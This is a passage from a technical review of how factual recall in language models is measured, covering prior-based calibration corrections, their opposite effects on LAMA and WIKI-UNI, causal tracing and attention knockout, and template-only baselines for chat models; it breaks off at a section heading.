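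Holtzman and colleagues tested their scoring method on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions, not on LAMA. It was the best or tied for the best on 62.5% to 86.7% of the sets, depending on the model. The largest GPT-3's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of school science, rose from 33.2% to 58.0%.

The random words from the dataset that Fei and colleagues used to reveal GPT-J's preference for "hate" also provide a correction, which they call domain-context calibration. It divides by

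P̄(y) = (1/M) × [P(y | random text 1) + … + P(y | random text M)],

where each random text has the average length of the real inputs and M is 20. Over 24 text-classification datasets, this improved F1 scores by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. The tests did not include factual recall. For "[X] was born in", the nearest equivalent would be to fill the slot with scrambled pieces of the names in the test.

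*Batch Calibration* drops artificial inputs altogether and averages over the real ones:

P̄(y) = (1/M) × [P(y | x₁) + … + P(y | x_M)].

About ten unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the bias well. On 13 classification tasks, this correction raised the score of the smaller of two of Google's 2023 PaLM 2 models from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4%. The larger model's score rose from 75.2% to 81.1% with this correction.

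These tasks did not include factual recall either. In factual recall, the correction would treat some of what the model knows about common answers as bias, as would any average over real subjects. This does little harm when the model is certain, but it could change the answer when the model is only fairly sure of a common answer such as "French".

*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) writes contextual, domain-context and batch calibration as one formula with different denominators. Domain-conditional PMI fits it too:

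ô = argmax over o of P(o | s, r) / π(o),

where π is the estimated prior. For factual probes, choosing a correction therefore means choosing among the placeholders and averages that researchers use for template-only baselines.

Later work has kept this formula and adjusted its parts. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) deals with prompts whose worked examples change from one question to the next, which alters the prior each time. Re-estimating the prior for every question requires extra runs of the model, so the paper proposes a way to update it with less computation. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), on a system in which models choose among fixed options, divides by π(o) to the power 0.75, which removes only part of the prior. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) still uses the original method, correcting label preferences with a single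 "N/A" input. Its only change is to set a minimum value for the denominator so that it cannot be zero.

All of these corrections need a fixed list of answers, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, so they don't fit free-form text. They suit a cloze prompt with a candidate list, but not a chat model that replies with a paragraph about Dante.

### Training a template to be neutral

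Wang and colleagues reduce the bias earlier, while optimising the template. Their method, MeCoD, starts from a template that P-tuning or prefix-tuning has already produced and trains it further to minimise

L = L_answer − λ₁ × H + λ₂ × L_contrast, with λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.1.

L_answer is the usual loss on the correct answers to the training facts. H is the entropy of the model's answers when each of the subject's tokens is replaced with a mask. Subtracting H from the loss rewards a template that doesn't favour particular answers. The entropy is calculated over plausible answers to the relation, which a small classifier selects from the 300 highest-scoring words. The last term uses the full prompt and moves the model's internal vector at the blank towards the vector for the correct answer and away from those for the other selected words.

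For BERT-base with P-tuning, the entropy of the ten highest-scoring answers rose from 1.75 to 2.14, close to its maximum of about 2.3. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 50.4% on LAMA and from 22.3% to 22.9% on WIKI-UNI. The other combinations of model and method gained between 0.5 and 2.0 points on each test.

Wang and colleagues' own ablation weakens their conclusion that reducing bias improves accuracy. When they left out the entropy term, accuracy on LAMA was still 50.3%, although the entropy was only 1.81. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on a more neutral template. The contrastive term or the extra training may account for it.

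We also don't know how neutral the template becomes for real subjects. MeCoD trains it to spread probability evenly across answers when a row of masks replaces the subject, and the entropy score tests it on the same kind of input. Training on facts still rewards common answers when the prompt contains a name. The template could therefore be neutral for masks but still favor common answers for names, which would explain why LAMA accuracy did not fall.

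### Subtracting vectors

The correction that Xu and colleagues propose was designed for factual probes, and works on the model's internal vectors instead of its probabilities. It has three steps:

1. Run the full prompt and record the vector V_full that the model computes at the blank, just before its output layer.
2. Run the template-only input and record the corresponding vector V_template.
3. Subtract V_template from V_full, pass the difference through the output layer, and choose the candidate with the highest score.

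They contrast this with methods that adjust probabilities. But the output layer is linear, so the two approaches choose almost the same answers. The layer gives each word o a score, or logit, of

ℓ(o) = w_o · V + b_o,

where w_o is the word's own vector and b_o is a fixed number, its bias term. The logit is also the logarithm of the word's probability plus a constant that is the same for every word. Passing the difference between the vectors through the layer gives

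w_o · (V_full − V_template) + b_o
= ℓ_full(o) − ℓ_template(o) + b_o
= log [P(o | s, r) / P(o | r)] + b_o + constant.

The constant doesn't affect the ranking, so the method chooses the answer with the highest value of

P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) × exp(b_o).

Apart from the last factor, this is contextual calibration with a template-only input. The factor disappears for Llama 2, whose output layer has no bias terms, provided that the vectors are taken after the model's final normalisation step. It remains for BERT. In the religion example, the ratios of 6 and 0.67 differ by a factor of 9, so "Christian" would score higher than "Muslim" only if its bias term were more than log 9 (about 2.2) larger.

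Logits that Wang and colleagues published for a different purpose show the calculation on real numbers. They asked BERT who developed the B-17 Flying Fortress, a bomber made by Boeing, using a template from P-tuning:

| Answer | Logit, full prompt | Logit, subject masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 13.8 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| Boeing | 13.0 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| IBM | 12.7 | 11.9 | 0.8 |

The model's answer was Atari, a video game maker. Subtracting the logits puts Boeing first by a wide margin. In the other example, the same calculation changes the model's answer for the native language of the English writer Douglas Adams from French to English.

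### Gains on WIKI-UNI, losses on LAMA

Over whole test sets, the correction had opposite effects. The scores below use typed scoring.

| Model and template | WIKI-UNI, before | After | LAMA, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, handwritten | 20.0% | 24.2% | 37.1% | 32.4% |
| BERT-base, LPAQA | 19.7% | 24.3% | 38.1% | 31.0% |
| BERT-base, AutoPrompt | 20.6% | 24.7% | 43.9% | 33.4% |
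| BERT-base, OptiPrompt | 23.1% | 25.7% | 49.7% | 34.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, handwritten | 27.5% | 31.9% | 51.9% | 48.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, LPAQA | 26.4% | 30.9% | 49.2% | 48.0% |

(For OptiPrompt on LAMA, the paper gives 49.4% in one place and 49.7% in another.)

Xu and colleagues interpret the gains on WIKI-UNI as an improved ability to retrieve facts, and the losses on LAMA as the removal of accuracy that prompt bias had inflated. They support the second claim by examining the answers that the correction turned from right to wrong. For AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, in up to about 90% of these cases, the template alone assigned the correct answer more than an even share of the probability.

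But the correction would produce this pattern regardless of which facts the model had learned. Suppose the correct answer c ranks first before the correction and another answer w displaces it. Then P(c) ≥ P(w) but P(c)/π(c) < P(w)/π(w), which requires π(c) > π(w). So, leaving aside BERT's bias terms, a correct answer can be displaced only by one with a lower template-only probability π. Losses will therefore fall mainly on answers that the template favours, including those the model had learned.

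In the religion example, the correction can reject a favoured answer even when the model gives it a high probability. "Christian" has a template-only probability of 0.90, so its ratio can't exceed 1/0.90, or 1.11. Suppose the model gives "Christian" 0.94 and "Muslim" 0.056 for a Christian subject. The ratios are 1.04 and 1.12, so the correction replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

The size of the losses does not settle the matter either. Giving the template's most likely answer for every subject scores 5.23% on LAMA with the handwritten templates and 6.36% with LPAQA. The correction lowered BERT-base's accuracy by 4.7 and 7.1 points, respectively. The LPAQA loss is larger than the model could have gained by repeating one answer, even after counting any answers the correction fixed. Some of the difference may be lucky guesses among the template's second- and third-ranked answers, and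 some may be facts that BERT had stored.

### What Bayes' rule predicts

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* gives the formula that explains both results. Let p(o) be the model's prior for an answer and q(o) the share of the test's facts for which that answer is correct. If the model is right about how strongly each answer points to the subject, and wrong only about how common the answers are, then the best probabilities for the test are

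q(o | s) ∝ p(o | s) × q(o) / p(o).

A correction that only divides by p(o) assumes that q(o) is the same for every answer. The paper notes that all earlier methods make this assumption. It makes the same assumption because its own estimates of q(o) were so unstable that using them reduced accuracy below that of the uncorrected model.

WIKI-UNI is built to satisfy the assumption, but LAMA violates it. When the true frequencies match the model's prior, q(o)/p(o) is 1 for every answer, so the uncorrected probabilities are already the best.

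A hypothetical model predicts whether people speak French or Italian, with a prior of 0.8 for French and 0.2 for Italian. Its evidence about each person points to the right language 75% of the time, whichever language that is. Even when the evidence points to Italian, French has the higher weight (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, against 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 for Italian), so the model predicts French for everyone. Dividing by the prior makes its predictions follow the evidence, so they are right for 75% of French speakers and 75% of Italian speakers.

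| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half French, half Italian | 50% | 75% | +25 |
| 80% French, 20% Italian | 80% | 75% | −5 |
| Italian speakers only | 0% | 75% | +75 |

The model and its evidence are the same in every row, so accuracy changes only because the mix of answers in the test changes. The same effect could produce a gain on WIKI-UNI and a loss on LAMA, even if the correction neither improved retrieval on WIKI-UNI nor exposed false knowledge on LAMA.

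This is compatible with the account by Xu and colleagues. In the second row, the uncorrected model scores 80% by giving everyone the same answer, so it is reasonable to call that score inflated. The corrected 75% better describes what the model can infer about individuals. But the five-point loss does not measure the inflation, because the correction also produced wrong answers for a quarter of the French speakers, for whom the prior had been compensating for misleading evidence.

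Holtzman and colleagues found the same reversal with real questions. ARC, a school science test, has an Easy part, which includes questions that simple retrieval or word-counting methods can answer, and a Challenge part, made up of questions those methods got wrong. Dividing by the prior lowered the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on the Easy part and raised it from 40.2% to 45.5% on the Challenge part. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the correct answers to easy questions are often stock phrases, which a model gives a high probability even without the question.

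The formula may also explain why the LAMA results conflict. The same kind of correction raised GPT-3's zero-shot accuracy by up to nine points in Zhao and colleagues' experiments but lowered BERT's and Llama 2's in Xu and colleagues'. GPT-3's answer could be any token, and its prior probably gave high probability to years and function words that are never correct. For these q(o) is zero, so removing them helps even on a skewed test. Typed scoring had already excluded them for BERT and Llama 2, so the only bias left to correct was among plausible answers, and that bias partly matched the distribution of correct answers in LAMA.

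A partial correction, which divides by p(o)^α, is a compromise between the two extremes and gives the best answers when q(o) is proportional to p(o)^(1 − α). *AnyJev Technical Report* uses α = 0.75. If the prior makes "Christian" 18 times as likely as "Muslim", using this value amounts to assuming that "Christian" is correct about twice as often as "Muslim". The value came from tests against known answers, and the report warns that the correction lowers accuracy when some answers are much more common than others. *Batch Calibration* also tried learning the strength of the correction from labelled examples, which raised average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%.

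For factual probes, a researcher could estimate q(o) by counting answers in a separate collection of Wikidata facts. Zhong and colleagues showed that such counts carry over to LAMA fairly well. Multiplying the ratios by these frequencies would give each answer a prior suited to LAMA. If BERT's accuracy on LAMA then rose above its uncorrected score, the template's bias must have been causing errors there too. But this would still test how well the model predicts LAMA's answers, and some of the accuracy would come from the frequencies rather than from the model.

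### Deleting the favoured answers

Xu and colleagues ran a further experiment to show that the correction helps on LAMA when prompt bias can't raise the score. They ranked the answers by template-only probability and deleted every fact whose correct answer was in the top k, with k up to 32. As k grew, the correction's effect on LAMA went from negative to positive, reaching +10.8 points for BERT-base with LPAQA templates. They concluded that the correction improves retrieval on LAMA as well.

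Deleting these facts removes the points that a model could earn by repeating the top k answers, but it also makes those answers wrong for every remaining fact. Replacing one of them with any other answer can then never lose a point and will sometimes gain one. Only changes among the other answers can lower the score. So a correction that pushes the top k answers down should look good on the filtered set, even if it was harmful on the full one.

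In the invented example, applying the filter means deleting the French speakers. The correction lowered accuracy by 5 points on the skewed test, but it raises accuracy by 75 points on the remaining Italian speakers, even though the model is the same in both tests. In terms of Bayes' rule, the filter sets q(o) to zero for exactly the answers to which the model gives the highest prior. The filtered test therefore favours the correction more than a balanced test does.

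WIKI-UNI shows the same effect. With handwritten templates and k = 32, BERT-base's uncorrected accuracy fell from 20.0% to 14.5%, while its corrected accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit of the correction roughly doubled, from about 4 points to 8. Xu and colleagues inferred that the full WIKI-UNI underestimates the benefit, because prompt bias still helps on a few of its facts. But those are also the facts that a method could get wrong by pushing the template's favoured answers too far down, so removing them from a balanced test hides the harm from over-correction.

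The filter also removes much of the test. At k = 32, 15,832 of LAMA's 34,017 facts remain for the handwritten templates and 11,832 for OptiPrompt. Since each template is biased toward different answers, the templates are tested on different questions.

A simple control would remove the k favourites from the candidate answers as well as from the facts, then compare accuracy with and without the correction. Neither version could then wrongly answer with a favourite, so any remaining gain would have to come from better choices among the other answers.

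### Which facts come back?

The gain of about four points on the full WIKI-UNI is the best evidence that a correction recovers something. The test is balanced, so the correction cannot benefit from how often each answer occurs. The extra correct answers must therefore come from information about the subjects that the template's bias had overridden. This agrees with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that a question's wording can outweigh a weakly stored fact.

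Llama 2 gained about as many points as BERT-base, so the problem did not disappear with a larger and newer model. It lost 7% of its score on LAMA, compared with 13% for the handwritten templates. A smaller loss would be expected if Llama 2's top answers led by wider margins, since a correction mostly changes answers that scored only slightly above the alternatives.

The corrected scores are also useful for comparing templates, because differences in the templates' priors have little effect on them. After correction, OptiPrompt's lead over the handwritten templates for BERT-base shrinks from 12.6 points to 1.7 on LAMA, and from 3.1 to 1.5 on WIKI-UNI. This is further evidence that most of the optimised templates' lead on LAMA came from a better fit to its answers. However, the comparison depends on how well the prior is estimated, and a mask may be a worse substitute for a subject's name among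 OptiPrompt's learned vectors than in an ordinary sentence.

Some of the recovered answers may reflect wording instead of facts. "Affiliated with the ___ religion" calls for an adjective such as "Christian", but some of LAMA's answers to this relation are nouns. For Afghanistan, the correction changed BERT's answer from "Christian" to "Islam", which is a real improvement because the first answer was factually wrong. But if a model had answered "Muslim", the benchmark would have marked it wrong, and a correction that lowered the scores of all adjectives could have produced the accepted answer by changing only the form of the word. Holtzman and colleagues describe this competition between surface forms.

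The correction also doesn't separate recalled facts from guesses based on the name. It removes the influence of the template but keeps everything that depends on the subject, including the spelling of the name. If "Ceccaldi" makes "Italian" ten times as likely as it is for people in general, dividing by the prior makes the model more likely to choose that wrong answer. The gain on WIKI-UNI therefore means that more answers are based on the subject, but some of these may still be guesses.

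To measure how well a model distinguishes between subjects, a researcher can use a metric that the correction cannot change. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* uses the area under the ROC curve. With two possible answers, this is the probability that the model ranks a random subject with the first answer above a random subject with the second. For native languages, a researcher would rank people by the model's odds of French over Italian and check how often a French speaker ranks above an Italian speaker. Dividing by a prior multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so the order stays the same. In the invented example, the result is 0.75 with or without the correction, for any mix of the two languages.

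When the paper applied this measure to GPT-2 XL on film reviews, the average was typically above 0.95 across different sets of worked examples, while the F1 score rarely reached 0.8 on the same scale. The model nearly always ranked the more positive of two reviews higher, but the prompt's bias often put the cutoff between positive and negative in the wrong place.

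## What differs inside the model between recall and a guess?

Accuracy scores don't show how a model arrived at an answer, so some researchers change something inside the model and observe the effect on the answer, usually to find out where the model stores facts. To study only stored facts, they keep only prompts that the model completes correctly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used 1,000 such prompts for GPT-2 XL. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J.

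This selection also includes every correct guess. In one example from Meng and colleagues, GPT-2 XL seems to have used the word "performing" in the prompt to guess that someone plays the piano. If such cases are common, an average over the sample mixes recall with guessing. Template-only and subject-only baselines can help separate the two before anyone looks inside the model.

### How many of the "known" facts could be guesses?

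Of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, Saynova and colleagues flagged 510 as possible guesses, mostly because of the template. Of the 816 whose subjects had more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views, they flagged 338. That leaves 478 prompts, or 40% of the sample, with a well-known subject and no detected cue. Some of these may still be lucky guesses, because CounterFact has only one prompt per fact and so can't be used to test whether the model gives the same answer when the prompt is reworded.

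A flag shows only that a guess was possible, and the name test is especially easy to trigger. It applied to 205 of the prompts and flagged 175, or 85% (the paper gives 92.5%). Because it flags so many correct answers, it does little to distinguish guesses from recall.

Some prompts also reveal the answer. Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 XL continue each template until it named the correct object, then used everything before that object as the prompt. This produced prompts ending in "plays the sport of ice", where "hockey" is the obvious completion for any athlete. Eight prompts, such as "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", contain the word "not". GPT-2 XL continues this example with "French", which counts as correct.

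### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find which of a model's internal states matter for an answer. It takes three runs:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the vector that each layer computes for each token.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model can no longer read the name properly.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one of the saved vectors.

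If the correct answer becomes more likely in the third run, the restored vector carried information that the answer depends on. The size of the change is the indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(o with noise and one vector restored) − P(o with noise).

GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer an average probability of 27.0% in the normal run and 8.5% in the noisy one. Apart from the end of the prompt, restoring a single vector had the largest average effect at the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers. Restoring the vector there at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 percentage points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs, which process each token's vector separately, and little came from attention, which moves information between tokens. Meng and colleagues proposed that when the model reaches the end of a subject's name, the middle MLPs retrieve what it has memorised about that subject.

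This method already includes both kinds of baseline. The noisy run is a template-only input that uses a damaged name instead of "N/A". GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so its vectors at the end of "Dante" are the same whether "was born in" or "died in" follows. When the subject comes first in the prompt, a peak at its last token therefore reflects a subject-only computation. The model may be retrieving many facts about Dante at that token, but it cannot yet be selecting his birthplace.

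Saynova and colleagues used the noisy run as a further check on their flags. They calculated how much of the answer's probability the noise removes:

share removed = [P(o normally) − P(o with noise)] / P(o normally).

If the noise works like a template-only input, the share of the answer's probability that it removes is 1 − P(o | r) / P(o | s, r). An answer that is four times as likely with the subject as without it would have a share of 0.75. The share tended to be smaller for answers flagged for prompt bias, with a correlation of −0.41. In 22 cases the noise made the answer more likely, and 18 of those had a prompt-bias flag. For templates ending in "is affiliated with the religion of", the answer was always "Islam". This is good evidence that the flags detect templates that favour the answer, but a model that knew the fact could produce the same result.

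### Attention knockout

Geva and colleagues studied when information about the subject reaches the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Information can only move between tokens through attention, so they blocked attention between chosen tokens. Their method, attention knockout, sets the attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity before the model converts scores into weights, which makes the weights zero. In GPT-2 XL, they blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time.

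Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which state the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the effect occurring in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that the model first builds up information about the subject, then passes the relation to the last token, and finally uses the relation to extract the right attribute.

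Knockout removes less information about the subject than a template-only input does, because the words after the subject can still attend to it. Some information about Dante may therefore reach the last token through "was born in".

### Four kinds of completion

To test whether these results describe recall, Saynova and colleagues built PRISM, a collection of prompts sorted by how the model probably completes them. They made a separate version for each of three models because models differ in their biases and stored facts. The table describes the version for GPT-2 XL.

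| Scenario | How the researchers selected prompts | Example | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences cut off before an ordinary word | "Benjamin later joined a number of": "other" | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Little-known subject; the answer is among the top three for only one paraphrase | "Joseph Clay was originally from": "Ohio" | 3,282 |
| Heuristics | Invented subject; the answer is among the top three for at least five paraphrases, and the filters detect one type of cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": "Japan" | 8,352 |
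| Exact recall | Well-known subject; the answer is correct, among the top three for at least five paraphrases, and free of detected cues | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": "Singapore" | 1,322 |

The cues are a template that favours the answer, a name that suggests it, and spelling overlap between the name and the answer. For instance, Llama 2 7B begins its answer with "Lim" when the prompt names an invented town called Limanaga.

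These rules are strict because they were meant to collect clear examples of each scenario, not to classify every prompt. But they also leave the heuristics set with only invented subjects and the exact-recall set with only well-known ones. A difference between the two sets could therefore come from how the model arrives at an answer or from whether it has encountered the subject before.

### What the interventions found

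Saynova and colleagues applied causal tracing to 1,000 prompts from each scenario. They divided each indirect effect by the total effect of the noise so that confident answers would not count more than others. Only exact recall had a clear peak in the middle MLPs at the subject's last token. For generic text and guesswork, the most important vectors were in the late layers at the prompt's last token. No position stood out for heuristics, though the subject's last token mattered more than it did for generic text. Results for Llama 2 7B and 13B led to the same conclusions.

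They then mixed 330 exact-recall prompts with 340 from heuristics and 330 from guesswork. The average again peaked in the middle layers at the subject's last token, although two thirds of the sample came from scenarios without such a peak. Suppose restoring the middle-layer vector at that token recovers 30% of the lost probability for exact recall and 5% for everything else. The average over the mixture is then about 13%, which still looks like a peak if other positions recover only 5%. Exact recall dominates the average even more when the results aren't divided by the total effect, because its answers tend to have higher probabilities.

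This proves that the peak in the earlier average is compatible with a large share of guesses, but Saynova and colleagues do not claim it proves that the earlier sample was such a mixture. The earlier conclusion about where recall happens still holds, and is clearer in the exact-recall set than in the mixture, but it may not apply to every correct answer in CounterFact.

Attention knockout in GPT-2 XL also separated the scenarios. The figures are the largest falls in the answer's probability:

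| Prompts | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | almost none | about 20% |
| Generic text | 7% | 50% |
| CounterFact sample (Geva and colleagues) | up to 60% | 35% to 45% |

For heuristics, the paper attributes the 20% to "non-relation" positions, but the term seems to mean words outside the subject. The 60% in the CounterFact sample lies between the values for exact recall and guesswork, and Saynova and colleagues suggest that the earlier study averaged over both.

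They also trained a small neural network to identify the scenario from the causal-tracing results for three tokens in each prompt. It was right for 73% of test cases for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% by chance. Generic text was the easiest to recognise, and the accuracies on the three factual scenarios alone work out at 67%, 73% and 70%. When the network labelled a GPT-2 XL completion as exact recall, it was right 80% of the time, but that figure depends on the test having equal numbers of each scenario. The network may also have partly learned to recognise familiar subjects.

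The internal pattern also varies with the model's confidence, even among prompts with the same label. When Saynova and colleagues repeated the tracing on the answers with the lowest probabilities in each set, the last token of the prompt became more important.

### Name cues and prompt bias have opposite effects

Blocking attention to the name hardly changes the average for heuristics, which is puzzling. If GPT-2 XL answers "Japan" because the name Hirashima Hideyoshi sounds Japanese, it has to use the name, so blocking attention to it should make "Japan" less likely.

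This is partly because the average combines two kinds of cue, prompt bias and name cues. When Saynova and colleagues analysed them separately, blocking the subject clearly raised the answer's probability for prompt bias and slightly lowered it for name cues. The rise makes sense if the template favours "Canada" for everyone and the name makes other countries slightly more likely, because blocking the name then leaves "Canada" with less competition. In causal tracing, the prompt's last token also mattered more, relative to the subject's last token, for prompt bias than for name cues.

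The small drop for name cues is harder to explain, and the researchers say it needs further analysis. Information from the name may move to the words after it in early layers and from there to the last token, or it may reach the last token in layers outside the nine that are blocked. Knockout is therefore a poor way to rule out a name cue, because the subject may have determined the answer even if blocking it barely changes that answer.

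### Do the subject and the relation contribute separately?

Using a template-only and a subject-only baseline together suggests that one part of an answer comes from the relation and another from the subject. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found some support for this inside Pythia-2.8B, a left-to-right model. A model's final score for each word is approximately a sum of contributions from its attention heads and MLPs, so the researchers could calculate how much each component adds to a given answer and divide a head's contribution according to the tokens it reads.

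They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads read the name and promote things associated with it. One such head promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country.
- Relation heads read the rest of the prompt and promote many answers of the right type, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads read both.
- The MLPs at the end of the prompt promote many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

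None of these is reliable alone, but the correct answer tends to receive support from several of them at once. Apart from a constant, the simplest version of this account gives an answer o the score

score(o) = A(s, o) + B(r, o) + C(o),

where A is the subject's contribution, B is the relation's, and C is the model's general preference for the word. Models turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so sums become products. If removing the subject removed only A, and removing the relation removed only B, the baselines would predict the full prompt exactly:

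P(o | s, r) ∝ P(o | s) × P(o | r) / P(o).

A researcher could run all four inputs to test this and compare the two sides. Where they match, dividing by the template-only probability removes the relation's contribution and leaves the subject's.

But even a perfectly additive model would cause trouble for the filters. Here are some invented scores for Dante, with C left out:

| | Florence | Ravenna | London | poet |
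|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dante" | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| "was born in" | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The name "Dante" alone leads to "poet" and the template alone to "London", but together they give "Florence", his correct birthplace. A filter that compares only the top answers would count this as recall. If "died in" supports the same cities to the same degree, the sum is unchanged and the model also answers "Florence" for where Dante died, although he died in Ravenna. The model associates Dante with Florence and both templates with cities, but does not distinguish his birthplace from his place of death.

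To get both facts right, the model needs a contribution I(s, r, o) that depends on the subject and the relation together. Neither baseline can measure this directly, because each removes either the subject or the relation. Ratio scores give this joint contribution twice the weight of the separate subject and relation contributions, A(s, o) and B(r, o). Apart from constants, the logarithm of KaRR is ½[A(s, o) + B(r, o)] + I(s, r, o), so a high score may come from the joint contribution or from strong separate ones alone.

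*Summing Up the Facts* reports signs of such a joint contribution. Mixed heads often favour the correct answer even in the part of their output that comes from the relation's words, because information about the subject has already reached those words. The prompt can also affect how strongly subject heads attend to the name. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The study used a small set of handwritten facts and kept only those whose correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions, so its sample may include guesses. A contribution from the name could be memory or a name cue.

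More recent work supports the idea that contributions add up, but not that they are independent. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied four open-weight models on facts whose answer depends on the year. It found that the year affects the answer through two parallel routes whose contributions add up, and that most prompts involve both. In one, information about the year passes directly to the last token. In the other, the year first changes the model's representation of the subject, and the relation affects which attention heads read that representation. The second route therefore combines the subject, relation and year before its contribution is added to that of the first.

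### Recall or a familiar subject?

PRISM's exact-recall set contains only correct answers about well-known subjects, so checking whether its internal pattern is specific to recall also requires wrong answers about well-known subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, by Cheang and colleagues, provides them. For example, a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago might wrongly say he was born there.

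Researchers gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 factual prompts, and it completed 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as driven by an association with the subject. They found 1,406 such errors and 7,381 others.

The errors driven by an association looked much like correct recall. The similarity in attention follows partly from how these errors were defined, but disturbing the vectors for the subject and the last token also had similar effects, which the definition did not use. For the other errors, the vectors at the last token stayed closer together across subjects, which Cheang and colleagues attribute to features shared by the prompt template. These errors come closest to what a template-only baseline measures.

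They then tested how well various signals separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for Llama-3-8B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Errors driven by an association | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Vector for the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
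| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The pattern that distinguishes exact recall in PRISM probably indicates that the model is drawing on strong associations with a familiar subject. This pattern helps rule out answers that come mainly from the template, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has stored the particular fact, as one would expect from the invented scores for Dante.

*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that linear directions in a model's internal vectors separate correct from incorrect recall before the model answers, and that this separation is robust to changes in context. The two findings may be compatible, because 84% of the errors in the experiment on Llama-3-8B were of the easily detected kind. A detector could therefore do well on errors as a whole and still miss most of those driven by an association. When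 Cheang and colleagues mixed the two kinds, detection scores were around 0.8.

The peak may not be in the same place in all models either. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and Llama models again relied on MLPs in fairly early layers at the subject's last token. Early attention mattered more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. A classifier trained on the pattern in GPT-2 XL could therefore misclassify recall in Qwen.

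Choe and colleagues sampled 100 CounterFact prompts that the model had answered correctly and did not filter them for cues. Since each model has its own biases, the share of guesses among these correct answers may differ between models, which could explain some of the apparent difference between architectures. Running the same comparison on a PRISM set for each model would show how much of the difference it explains.

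## Do the baselines still matter for large instruction-tuned models?

Causal tracing and attention knockout need access to a model's internal states, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't provide for their main chat models. Researchers who want to know whether GPT-5 recalled a fact or guessed it can only study its answers. Template-only and subject-only baselines require nothing more than those answers, but chat models, which are also trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation, respond to these inputs differently from BERT.

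### Getting a chat model to guess

BERT always predicts a word for "[MASK] was born in [MASK]". A chat model that receives "Where was N/A born?" may ask who the user means or point out that the name is missing. These replies are sensible, but they don't show which city the model would guess for an unnamed person.

A model may also misinterpret a prompt that leaves out the subject. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) gave Qwen 2 72B a sentence about the city that hosted the Eurovision Song Contest in "the person's year of birth", without naming the person. The model continued it with "the most popular place to be born in the UK".

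Clear instructions help. For chat models, Yang and colleagues put a blank at the end of each sentence and asked for only the missing words, with no explanation. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* used a similar instruction that limits the answer to one word. A researcher can also force a choice by listing the possible answers. These are some possible prompts for the fact (Dante, born in, Florence), each followed by the same list of cities:

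| Input | Prompt | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | Fill in the blank: Dante was born in ____. | The model may explain instead of answering |
| Template-only, placeholder | Fill in the blank: A person was born in ____. | The model may ask who the person is |
| Template-only, average | The full prompt with many invented names | The names may suggest a country |
| Subject-only | Going only by the name, which city is Dante most likely to come from? | The model may recall the poet |
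| Content-free | Choose one of these cities. | The model may favour the first on the list |

Shuffling the answer options deals with the last problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked each multiple-choice question eight times, with the right answer appearing twice in each of the four positions.

The researcher also has to decide how to handle refusals. If the model may answer "I don't know" to the full prompt, it should have the same option in the baselines, which then show how often it guesses in normal use. Forcing a choice shows what it would guess if it had to. If the full prompt forces a choice but the baselines allow refusals, a model could look knowledgeable just because it declined to guess when the subject was missing.

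### Probabilities and samples

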